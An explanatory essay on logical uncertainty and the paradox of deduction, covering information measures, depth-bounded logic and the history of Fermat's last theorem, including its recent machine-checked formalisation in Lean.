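# Logical Uncertainty and the Gap Between Information and Its Consequences

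## What is it to have all the information and not know the answer?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. Someone who has written down a long multiplication but not yet worked it out is logically uncertain about the answer, and can find it by calculating. Empirical uncertainty, by contrast, comes from missing information, as when someone doesn't know what a sealed envelope contains and must open it to find out. The study of logical uncertainty belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, though logicians and computer scientists have done much of the work. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, trace it back to Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of statistics, and to George Boole, who tried in the nineteenth century to unite logic with probability.

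Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, used a black box to distinguish lacking information from not knowing what that information implies. A ball enters the box through a single input chute, passes through an extremely complicated contraption of ramps and levers, and drops out of one of two output chutes. One person does not know which contraption the box contains. However well she reasons, she cannot tell where the ball will come out, because some of the possible machines send it left and others send it right. A second person has the full blueprint and understands how every part works. The blueprint allows only one outcome, but he may not know which, because he has not had time to trace the ball's whole path. In the abstract that accompanied MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein described the second case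 in terms of software, where a reasoner can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs.

Philosophers often model a person's information as the set of possibilities that it leaves open. Learning more rules out possibilities, and the person has all the information needed to answer a question once the answer is the same in every possibility that remains. In this sense, the blueprint gives the man all the information he needs to answer the question of the chutes. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, objects that on this model a consequence of one's information can never be informative, although consequences plainly do inform people. The man with the blueprint, for example, could still learn something by working out that the ball will come out on the left. Until he does, this is implicit information for him, meaning that his information entails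 it but he has not derived it.

One situation can contain both kinds of uncertainty. In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two hidden cards, and all players share five cards on the table. Once the shared cards are face up, a player can see seven cards, so the opponent holds one of the 990 possible pairs from the other 45. Which pair it is is a missing fact, because the player can't work it out by thinking. The number of pairs that beat the player's own hand is a missing consequence, because the rules and the visible cards determine it, but hardly anyone could count them at the table. So the player is uncertain about both the opponent's cards and the odds that the visible cards imply. Even after the opponent turns the cards over, a beginner may fail to notice a straight.

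### Premises, proofs and computations

A consequence is a statement that must be true if certain other statements, the premises, are true. "Socrates is mortal" is a consequence of "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", and almost anyone sees this at once. Fermat's last theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, is also a consequence of more basic mathematical statements, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to derive it.

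An axiom is a premise that a theory adopts without proof. For instance, the Peano axioms, a standard basis for arithmetic, include the statement that zero does not come directly after any natural number. A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. For example, 12 is 2 times 6, and any number that is 2 times a whole number is even, so 12 is even.

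Many consequences can be found by calculation, which requires an algorithm, a procedure whose steps are exact enough for a person or a machine to carry out mechanically. Euclid's algorithm, for example, determines whether two numbers have a common divisor greater than 1. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continues dividing each remainder by the next until the remainder is zero. The last remainder before zero is the greatest common divisor. For 35 and 12 the remainders are 11, 1 and 0, so the two numbers have no common divisor greater than 1.

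An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use polynomial time as a formal substitute for "feasible". The match is rough, since a running time that grows with the hundredth power of the input's length is also polynomial but would be useless in practice. Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, the number of divisions it needs grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by trying every smaller number in turn, is not polynomial, because its work doubles with each added binary digit. The distinction still matters in practice. According to the same entry, there are numbers of around 400 decimal digits whose factors nobody knows and nobody could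 now find with any available equipment. Someone who writes such a number on a sheet of paper has all the information there is about its factors but does not know what they are.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. People also have credences about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The conjecture was still unproved, so they had to ask how strongly the new result supported it. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including obscure ones as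 well as obvious ones like "either it will rain or it will not".

That demand is one form of an idealisation called logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), which credits the logician Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962, states it for knowledge: an agent who knows something knows all its consequences. A logically omniscient person who had just learned the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win. The idealisation is useful because theorists in game theory and computer science sometimes want agents who reason "as hard as logically possible" about their own information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* notes.

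Every real reasoner is bounded by limited time, memory and computing power, like a chess player with two minutes left on the clock. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to contrast an idealized reasoner with a bounded one. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given series of button presses, so his uncertainty is all empirical. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot hold a complete and accurate model of it. Whenever she plans, she faces both empirical and logical uncertainty. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) offers a modest standard for agents like her. Given what an agent knows, a strategy has a definite set of possible outcomes, but the agent generally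 cannot compute it. She works instead with the outcomes she expects, and her expectations count as correct if they include everything that could really happen.

### The test of unlimited computing power

Writers on the subject usually tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart by asking how much would remain if the person had unlimited computing power but made no new observations. The part that would disappear is logical, and the rest is empirical or a matter of chance.

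If a coin has landed under somebody's hand, you have to lift the hand to learn which side is up, even with unlimited computing power. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Ruby and abramdemski ask whether the googolth digit of pi, the one in position 10¹⁰⁰, is odd. Nobody has come anywhere near computing that digit. But the definition of pi fixes it, and known algorithms would reach it if they could run for long enough, so the uncertainty is logical. In an early draft of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues remark that "reasoning alone in a dark room" can change one's beliefs about this second kind of question.

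Lacking information and not having worked out its consequences may look the same from the outside. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an observer who knows what algorithm a computer is running but is unsure of its output. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss that she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and she has not worked that out. Only in the second case does she have enough information to find the answer herself.

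A weather forecaster has readings from a limited number of places and a set of physical equations for the movement of air. With unlimited computing power, she could work out everything these imply about tomorrow's weather, which no existing computer can do. She still would not know the wind and temperature where nobody took a measurement, and small differences there can lead to different weather. So the test divides her uncertainty into two kinds. Garrabrant and colleagues think that in practice people are usually unsure both how the world is and what that implies.

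The test's result depends on what a person knows, so the question about the black box is logical for someone with the blueprint and empirical for someone without it. A question can also be logical even when thinking is not the sensible way to answer it. The man with the blueprint could drop a ball in and watch. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of someone choosing between quicksort and mergesort to sort a set of data. She knows that quicksort is typically faster, but not whether it is faster on this data. She could find out by running both, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. Her uncertainty is still logical, because the two programs and the data determine the answer. Whether the test marks a difference in kind is disputed.

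MIRI's examples of logical uncertainty include whether a certain Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, ever halts. Running the machine for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but running it can never show that it doesn't. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every machine. MIRI's comment that one could determine such truths in principle is therefore too strong for some of them. If "unlimited" means any finite amount of computing, however large, then some questions about fully known programs fail the test, although no observation would settle them either.

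### Other names for the same things, and the same names for other things

Some writers call empirical uncertainty "environmental", because it concerns the reasoner's surroundings. Logical uncertainty is also called logical non-omniscience. The word "logical" can mislead, since the uncertain statement need not be about logic. MIRI attributes the name mainly to history. Researchers wanted to describe reasoning about software, and a claim such as "this program will halt" can be expressed as a sentence of logic, so they treated someone's credence in the claim as credence in that sentence.

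"Epistemic" is a more serious source of confusion. Some writers use it for empirical uncertainty alone, but in statistics and psychology it covers any uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, as opposed to aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with Barack Obama's decision to send soldiers to a compound in Pakistan where American intelligence suspected that Osama bin Laden was living. Obama described the evidence as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, so this uncertainty was epistemic. The raid's success depended partly on luck and on machinery that might fail, so the uncertainty about it was largely aleatory.

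An uncertainty can move from one of these categories to the other while a person's information stays the same. Before someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, its colour is a matter of chance. Once the ball is drawn but still hidden, its colour is a settled fact that the onlooker does not know, as with the coin under the hand. Even small children seem to respond to this change. Fox and Ulkumen report an experiment in which Robinson and colleagues asked children aged four to six to catch a coloured block by putting trays under an orange door and a green one. When the experimenter had not yet drawn the block, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it and kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, apparently their best guess. The experiment concerns only chance and ignorance, because the children could not have worked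 out the colour by thinking in either condition.

Both people at the black box fall on the epistemic side of this division, because each lacks knowledge of something that is already settled. Empirical and logical uncertainty are two ways of lacking knowledge, but the statistical vocabulary has no separate words for them. *It's all in your head* (2026) says that gathering more information might in principle reduce uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. That fits the sealed envelope well but the unfinished multiplication badly, since there is no information left to gather. Fox and Ulkumen come closer when they attribute epistemic uncertainty to missing information or missing expertise, giving the example of a person who doubts whether she has answered an exam question correctly. But exam questions differ in whether the candidate is missing information. A history candidate who cannot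 give the date of a battle lacks a fact that no effort in the examination hall will produce, while a mathematics candidate may have every premise she needs on the exam paper and still not know the answer.

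## How can a deduction teach anything if its conclusion is already in the premises?

A student whose mathematics exam paper states every premise still learns something by working out the answer, but it is hard to say what. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave this difficulty its best-known form in a 1934 logic textbook. They argued that if the conclusion of an inference is not contained in the premises, it does not follow from them and the inference is invalid. If it is contained in them, it is nothing new and the inference is useless. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, quotes their result that "inferences cannot be both valid and useful". Philosophers call this the paradox of inference. Most replies grant that the conclusion is in the premises in one sense and look for another sense in which it is new.

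An older form of the complaint concerns the syllogism, the two-premise argument at the centre of Aristotle's logic. A standard example is that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of Socrates, if he is a man. So nobody can be justified in asserting the general premise while still unsure whether Socrates is mortal, which leaves the argument nothing to prove. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill agreed that every syllogism, considered as a proof of its conclusion, begs the question.

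Mill answered that the real inference happens before the syllogism, and that all inference goes from particular cases to other particular cases. People have observed that John, Thomas and many others have died, and they infer that others like them will die too. They could infer this directly about the Duke of Wellington, who was alive when Mill wrote, without thinking "all men are mortal". The general statement is a record of the inference, which saves going back over the evidence each time, and the syllogism is a way of reading that record correctly.

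This may well be how people come to believe that everyone dies, but many general premises do not summarise observations. Suppose a club decides that everyone who joined before 1990 pays half the fee. The treasurer finds in the register that Anna joined in 1987 and works out that she pays half. Nobody had to consider Anna's fee before adopting the rule, so the treasurer can be justified in accepting the general premise without already knowing the conclusion. That answers the charge of begging the question, but the paradox remains, because once she knows both the rule and the date, the conclusion is contained in what she knows. Mill's answer doesn't remove the paradox either. He puts all the learning into the step from past deaths to future ones, where the uncertainty is empirical, so he can't explain how the man with the blueprint learns anything from premises that leave only one outcome open.

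### Counting what a sentence rules out

The Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who founded logical empiricism in the 1920s, opposed both Mill's attempt to base logic and mathematics on experience and Kant's claim that pure reason can add to our knowledge. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, explains that this left them with the view that logical truths hold because of what words mean and carry no information, since only experience can increase information. This view makes deduction very safe, because an inference that adds nothing cannot add a falsehood. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, quote Michael Dummett's objection that, on this account, anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would thereby know all its theorems, which is plainly false.

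In 1953 Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel turned the account into a measure. They started from Karl Popper's earlier use of the idea that a statement is informative to the extent that it rules things out. *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents* (D'Agostino, 2013) illustrates this idea with tomorrow's weather. If we consider only whether it will rain and whether it will be windy, there are four possible states. "It will rain" rules out two of them, "it will rain and be windy" rules out three, and "it will rain or it will not" rules out none.

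Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the information in a statement A by its probability before any evidence comes in:

inf(A) = log₂(1 / Pr(A))

Less probable statements carry more information. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of possibilities when they are all equally likely. In the weather example, "it will rain" carries 1 bit and "it will rain and be windy" carries 2. "It will rain or it will not" carries 0 because its probability is 1.

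To model the syllogism, we need a slightly larger world with two people, Socrates and Plato, each of whom is either a man or not and either mortal or not. That gives four combinations for each person and 16 states in all, which we can treat as equally likely. "All men are mortal" rules out being a man and not mortal, which leaves three combinations for each person and nine states in all. Adding "Socrates is a man" leaves one combination for Socrates, a mortal man, and still three for Plato.

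| What one has learned | States left, out of 16 | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All men are mortal | 9 | 0.8 bits |
| Socrates is a man | 8 | 1 bit |
| Both premises | 3 | 2.4 bits |
| Socrates is mortal | 8 | 1 bit |
| Both premises and the conclusion | 3 | 2.4 bits |

On its own, the conclusion carries 1 bit of information. After the premises it adds nothing, because Socrates is mortal in all three remaining states. The premises carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone, since "Socrates is a man" leaves a third of the states once the general premise is in place, but would leave half of them on its own. All of that extra information arrives with the second premise, before anyone has drawn the conclusion.

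A valid conclusion adds zero information whatever probabilities we assign to the states, because it has probability 1 given the premises, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. This holds for every valid deduction, from the syllogism about Socrates to the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

The measure also has an odd consequence at the other end of the scale. A contradiction is true in no state, so it rules out every state and carries more information than any consistent statement. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this, and remarked that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". Popper, who wanted to measure the content of scientific theories, held that an inconsistent theory has none, because every statement and its opposite both follow from it. On Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, someone who had not noticed that two of her premises conflict would hold more information than anyone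 whose premises are consistent, because the amount depends only on the sentences and not on what people have noticed about them.

### Is the novelty only in the mind?

Carl Hempel, another logical empiricist, thought the zero was correct. In a 1945 essay, he gave the example of inferring "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle", where the conclusion obviously repeats part of the premise. He held that all deductions do this, though the repetition may be harder to see. In his view, Pythagoras's theorem contains nothing "objectively or theoretically new" beyond the postulates of geometry, but it may be psychologically new, because a person can accept the postulates without being aware of everything they imply.

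In 1973, Jaakko Hintikka called this situation the "scandal of deduction". He thought it as disquieting as the unsolved problems of induction, which the philosopher C. D. Broad had called a scandal of philosophy. Any clever first-year student, told that deductions carry no information, would ask in what sense they do tell us something, since otherwise logic and mathematics would be pointless. Hempel's answer did not satisfy Hintikka. If nothing objective changes when a mathematician proves a theorem, he wrote, then the proof is a kind of "intellectual psychoanalysis" that removes the mental blocks that kept people from seeing what was in front of them.

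This is closer to mockery than to argument. Hempel could reply that a change in what somebody is aware of is a real change, and often an important one. A better reason to doubt him is that the difficulty of a deduction does not vary from person to person as mental blocks do. Everyone who tries to factor one of the 400-digit numbers that are still out of reach fails because the task takes too much work, however calm or attentive they are. D'Agostino concludes that the result of a hard inference can be new in an objective sense, because no feasible procedure extracts it from the premises.

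Hempel's triangle example is persuasive because anyone can see the repetition. Floridi uses a similarly simple example to defend the view that logical truths carry zero information. If you want to know the time and somebody tells you that it is either 5 p.m. or not, you have learned nothing. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, D'Agostino replies that the case changes when a logical truth is too complicated for the hearer to recognise as one, because she then cannot distinguish it from an informative statement. Likewise, when an inference is hard, learning that the conclusion follows may change what a person decides to do.

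Decades before the Vienna Circle, Gottlob Frege argued that conclusions can be contained in the premises and still extend our knowledge. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he wrote that the consequences of a good definition are contained in it as plants are contained in their seeds, not as beams are contained in a house. The beams can be picked out while the house is standing, but a plant has to grow before anyone can see it. Frege was arguing against Kant, who held that an analytic judgement, one that is true by virtue of its concepts alone, only separates a concept into the parts already thought in it. Frege believed that arithmetic was purely logical but still taught us things, because nobody could see in advance what would follow from its definitions.

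Frege's image fits mathematics better than Hempel's triangle does, though it gives no way to measure how much deduction a particular conclusion requires. It also raises the question, which Frege did not pursue, of what corresponds to the water and air that a seed needs to become a plant, since a deduction is supposed to use only its premises.

### Hintikka's surface information

Ludwig Wittgenstein attributed the appearance of novelty to notation. He wrote in the *Tractatus* that in a suitable notation we could recognise what follows from what by mere inspection. The truth table comes close to such a notation for propositional logic, which deals with whole sentences and the ways "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" build new ones from them. It has one row for every combination of true and false among the basic sentences. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every row where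 all of them are true, and anyone can check that by reading down the columns.

No such table exists for first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" and can express relations between individuals, such as parenthood. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every inference in this logic, whether it is valid. Hintikka argued that Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure is therefore close to absurd as an account of the information people have. We want a notion of information partly to review what we know and what we don't, which we can't do if there is in principle no way to calculate how much information a sentence contains.

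Hintikka distinguished depth information from surface information. Depth information is the same as Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure, which no algorithm can compute in general and deduction never increases. Surface information is computable, and deduction can increase it. The two differ because surface information counts a contradictory possibility as open until reasoning exposes the contradiction. Reasoning then rules out that possibility, much as an observation would rule out an ordinary one.

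Hintikka connected the growth of surface information with steps that bring new individuals into an argument. For example, to get from "everyone has a parent" to "everyone has a grandparent", one takes an arbitrary person, that person's parent, and the parent's parent. The premise relates only two people at a time, so the reasoner has to introduce a third. Hintikka compared such steps to what Kant called synthetic a priori reasoning, which adds to our knowledge without new experience.

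Critics of Hintikka's account, including Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson in 2008, objected that it covers too few deductions. According to D'Agostino and Floridi, surface information increases only in some inferences that involve relations. It never increases in monadic predicate logic, where every predicate applies to one thing at a time. Traditional syllogisms belong to monadic logic because predicates like "is a man" and "is mortal" are each true or false of a single individual. So the inference about Socrates still adds no information on Hintikka's account, as on Bar-Hillel and Carnap's.

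Surface information doesn't increase in propositional logic either, and Hintikka thought this was correct. Because a mechanical test for validity exists, he described the truths of propositional logic as tautologies that carry no new information. His account can therefore tell the student what the argument about grandparents teaches, but it can't explain how any argument built from "or" and "if", however long, could teach something.

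### Information that one has to assume

The test that reassured Hintikka is often impossible to carry out. Each additional basic sentence doubles the number of rows in a truth table, so a table for 100 basic sentences has more than 10³⁰ rows. A machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods handle many particular cases quickly, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on all cases. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that such a method would also yield polynomial-time solutions to a large class of other problems for which none are known. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. D’Agostino and Floridi therefore apply Hintikka's own complaint to the logic he had exempted. If we cannot in practice calculate how much information a sentence contains, the measure is of little use for reviewing what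 we know.

D'Agostino traces the paradox of inference to a switch between truth and information. A valid inference preserves truth, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. But the inference is useless only if anyone who holds the information in the premises already holds the information in the conclusion. On his account, a person who understands a sentence should be able to tell in practice, not only in principle, whether she holds the information that it is true, the information that it is false, or neither. Nothing guarantees that every valid inference preserves information in this sense.

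The word "or" shows how truth and information differ. "Ben took the tram or the bus" is true only if at least one of its halves is true. But a person can have the information that Ben took one or the other without having the information that he took the tram or that he took the bus. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore replace the truth tables with rules for what a person may conclude from the information she actually holds. If she holds "p or q" and that p is false, she may conclude q. If she holds "p and q", she may conclude each half. There are similar rules for "not" and "if".

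Modus ponens is the inference from "if p then r" and p to r. Let p be "Ben took the tram" and r be "Ben passed the town hall". A reasoner who holds both premises can conclude r using only information she already has, because the meaning of "if" rules out a true conditional with a true first part and a false second part. D'Agostino and Floridi compare this to an easy move in sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one that fits in an empty cell. They assign such inferences depth 0.

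Now let q be "Ben took the bus", and suppose the reasoner holds three premises: "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". It follows that Ben passed the town hall, but the rules alone will not get her there. To use "p or q" she needs the information that one half is false. To use either conditional she needs the information that its first part is true or that its second part is false, and she has neither. She can reach the conclusion like this:

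1. She supposes that p is true. Then "if p then r" gives her r.
2. She drops that supposition and supposes instead that p is false. Then "p or q" gives her q.
3. From q and "if q then r" she again gets r.
4. Since p is either true or false, and r followed both times, she drops the supposition and concludes r.

Her information never included "Ben took the tram" or "Ben did not take the tram". She assumed each temporarily and then gave it up. D'Agostino and Floridi call such an assumption virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear briefly and vanish. So a deduction may take in something from outside, as Frege's seed does. They make the same point with the inhabitants of Flatland, the two-dimensional world of Edwin Abbott's novel. Two triangles may be mirror images that cannot be laid exactly on top of each other by sliding them within the plane, so somebody has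 to lift one out and turn it over. A Flatlander could follow this reasoning only by imagining a space outside her world.

The inference about Ben has depth 1, because it needs virtual information but never one supposition inside another. At depth 2, a reasoner may suppose that p is true and, while still supposing it, suppose something further about q. In general, a conclusion follows at depth k if, for some p, it follows at depth k − 1 both from the premises with p added and from the premises with "not p" added. D'Agostino and Floridi limit only how deeply suppositions are nested, so a reasoner may make as many as she likes one after another, keeping the results as she goes.

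Every valid inference in propositional logic has a finite depth. If a reasoner supposes a value for each basic sentence in turn, she gets one row of the truth table, and she can work out everything in that row at depth 0. So an inference with ten basic sentences never needs more than ten levels of supposition, and usually needs far fewer.

This gives D'Agostino and Floridi an answer to Cohen and Nagel. Valid inferences of depth 0 bring nothing new, but those of greater depth do, because the reasoner can reach the conclusion only by going beyond the information in the premises and coming back. An inference becomes more informative as its depth increases.

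The inference about Socrates still scores zero on this scale. In a world that contains only Socrates and Plato, "all men are mortal" means that if Socrates is a man he is mortal, and likewise for Plato. The reasoner combines the half about Socrates with the premise that he is a man, and concludes by modus ponens that he is mortal. If D'Agostino and Floridi are right, this syllogism tells us nothing new, as its critics said, but those critics were wrong to extend the charge to deduction in general.

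### What each level costs

Deciding whether an inference is valid takes more steps as the depth increases. Let n be the total number of symbols in the premises and the proposed conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi show that deciding whether the conclusion follows at depth 0 takes a number of steps at most proportional to n². For depth k they give the bound n²ᵏ⁺², which is n⁴ at depth 1 and n⁶ at depth 2. For an inference with 100 symbols, these three bounds are proportional to ten thousand, a hundred million and a trillion.

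Under D'Agostino's later definition, a reasoner may suppose any sentence that occurs within the premises or the conclusion, not only the basic ones. The bound is then nᵏ⁺², which for the same 100 symbols is a million at depth 1 and a hundred million at depth 2. All these figures are upper limits, and a particular inference may take much less.

At any fixed depth the running time is polynomial, but the exponent rises with the depth, so no single power of n covers every depth. Every level of the system can therefore be tractable even though the full logic is probably intractable. The levels also offer a formal way to describe how people differ in how far they can follow an argument. Christopher Cherniak complained in 1986 that philosophers had no theory of which inferences are difficult, and that without one they could predict little from a person's beliefs and desires. D'Agostino suggests,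 as a hypothesis for experiments to test, that depth might measure the mental effort needed to see that an inference is valid.

### Does depth measure what people learn?

Two examples give reason to doubt the hypothesis. D'Agostino and Floridi include a deduction with seven premises and eleven further steps, none of which uses a supposition. It therefore has depth 0 and counts as completely uninformative, although few people would see the conclusion on reading the premises. The second example is a chain of a thousand conditionals, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, together with p₁. Each step is modus ponens, so the last link has depth 0, just like the first, but a person could easily give up or lose her place before reaching it.

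"It will rain or it will not", on the other hand, does not have depth 0. There are no premises to apply the rules to, so a reasoner has to suppose that it will rain, then suppose that it won't, and notice that the sentence is true either way. On this scale, one of the most obvious sentences in logic is deeper than an argument with eleven steps. D'Agostino and Floridi answer that people rarely use such sentences in ordinary reasoning, and that tractability is a property of infinite classes of cases, not single ones. This is a fair defence of depth as a way of classifying computational problems, but a weaker defence of it as a measure of what a person learns, because people learn from single cases.

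The depth of an inference also depends on how depth is defined. D'Agostino and Floridi consider an alternative definition that puts an inference at the lowest level if the basic rules alone can derive a contradiction from the premises and the negation of the conclusion. The inference about Ben would then drop to the lowest level, because if he did not pass the town hall, he took neither the tram nor the bus, which contradicts the first premise. They reject this definition because it breaks the usual rule that valid steps can be chained. A first result might follow from the premises, and a second from the premises together with the first, without the second following from the premises alone. They concede that someone who does not mind this might prefer the alternative. Even then, it would not cover all of propositional logic.

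A smaller difficulty is that the basic rules can't be used to derive p from "p or p" without first supposing something, even though anyone who accepts "p or p" and understands "or" should be able to conclude p. D'Agostino and Floridi either add a special rule or rewrite every "p or p" as p before starting. They admit that neither fix is very elegant.

The most serious problem for the proposal, as an account of logical uncertainty, is ordinary calculation. D'Agostino and Floridi observe that once a reasoner holds the truth value of every basic sentence, reasoning at depth 0 settles every sentence built from them. In long multiplication, if the two numbers are written in binary and each basic sentence states that a certain digit is 1, every digit of the product can be expressed by joining these sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Somebody who has both numbers in front of her has the value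 of every basic sentence, so the whole product follows at depth 0. Factoring the product differs because the digits of the factors are unknown, and the reasoner may have to suppose some of them.

This result follows from D'Agostino's definition of holding information. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* he writes that a person actually holds the information that a sentence is true if she has a feasible procedure for obtaining it. Anyone who has learned long multiplication has such a procedure, so by this definition the exam candidate holds the answer to every multiplication on the paper before she works any of them out.

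## Do a syllogism and Fermat's last theorem differ in kind or in degree?

Almost anyone can follow the syllogism about Socrates, but Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for whole numbers n above 2, went unproved for more than 350 years. Yet both conclusions follow from their premises by steps small enough for a machine to check. This suggests that they differ only in degree, because the theorem needs far more steps and mathematicians had to work out which ones.

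### From the margin to the proof

Pierre de Fermat wrote the statement in the margin of a book in the 1630s and added that he had a marvellous proof. Nobody has found it, and McLarty (2024), in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, thinks Fermat soon came to believe that he had no proof for exponents above 4. He did prove the case of exponent 4, using a method called infinite descent. He showed that any solution would lead to another with smaller numbers, and so on without end. Positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking for ever, so there is no solution.

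The proof for exponent 4 also covers 8, 12 and every other multiple of 4, because a⁸ is the fourth power of a². Similarly, a solution for exponent 15 would give one for exponent 3. Every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so only the odd primes remained to be proved.

Leonhard Euler published a proof for exponent 3 in 1770, though he did not properly justify some steps. Others proved the cases of 5 and 7 in the early nineteenth century. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof for every exponent. He split aᵖ + bᵖ into factors using complex numbers, and assumed that numbers of this sort, like whole numbers, break down into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville pointed out that Lamé had not proved this assumption, and Ernst Kummer showed that it is false for exponent 23. Kummer found a way around the failure in many cases. According to Wolfram, in *Fermat's Last Theorem*,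 he proved the theorem for all exponents below 37, and by the 1990s computers had extended his method to all exponents up to several million.

Each of these results covers infinitely many choices of a, b and c, but no number of them covers every exponent. The proof that does so began with a curve. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey considered what would follow if some a, b and c did satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and used them to write down the equation

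y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ)

This equation describes an elliptic curve. Number theorists, who had studied such curves for other reasons, had conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, which means roughly that a highly symmetrical function encodes its arithmetic. Frey suspected that his curve could not be modular, and Ken Ribet proved this in 1990. Andrew Wiles then set out to prove that all semistable elliptic curves, a large class that would include Frey's, are modular. He announced a proof in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months into the checking. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the proof in May 1995.

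The end of this argument is a syllogism. All semistable elliptic curves are modular, and Frey's curve would be a semistable elliptic curve, so it would be modular. But Ribet had shown that it would not be modular, so there is no such curve and no solution to Fermat's equation. Someone who accepts these premises can follow this about as easily as the argument about Socrates, and the difficulty is in proving the premises.

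The published proofs of those premises leave out steps that experts find obvious, and rely on earlier theorems. Buzzard's *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* puts the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles at around 150 pages, with many references. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude write out the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this took about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. The code also relies on an existing library of formalised mathematics and adapts 106 files from earlier projects. One of those projects, described in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (2025), had formalised the proof for the exponents that Kummer's method handles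 most directly.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026) reports that he also said the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics, because it follows the early literature faithfully. Because it adds nothing new, it shows that the argument mathematicians already accepted breaks down into steps a machine can check. The inference about Socrates takes one line of Lean, while the formalisation of Fermat's last theorem takes 13 million. Most of that code is machine-written and a tidier version could be shorter, but no one expects a proof anywhere near one line long.

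### Finding a proof and checking one

The number of lines measures how much there is to check, which may have little to do with how hard the proof was to find. In 1769 Euler conjectured that for n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Two cubes could not make a cube, three fourth powers could not make a fourth power, and so on. If Euler had been right, Fermat's last theorem would have followed. But in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a paper of two sentences with this counterexample:

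27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can check by hand. Lander and Parkin found the numbers by searching on a computer. There are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, and nobody could have known in advance that searching up to 144 would be enough. For almost two centuries, a schoolchild given the right four numbers could have refuted Euler's conjecture in an afternoon.

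Bad proofs are easier to produce than good ones. By Anthropic's count, people produced 621 incorrect attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem in the first year after a prize for a proof was announced in 1908. The gap in the first version of Wiles's proof also shows that checking can be hard for people, even though a machine could check a fully written-out proof just by comparing each line with the rules.

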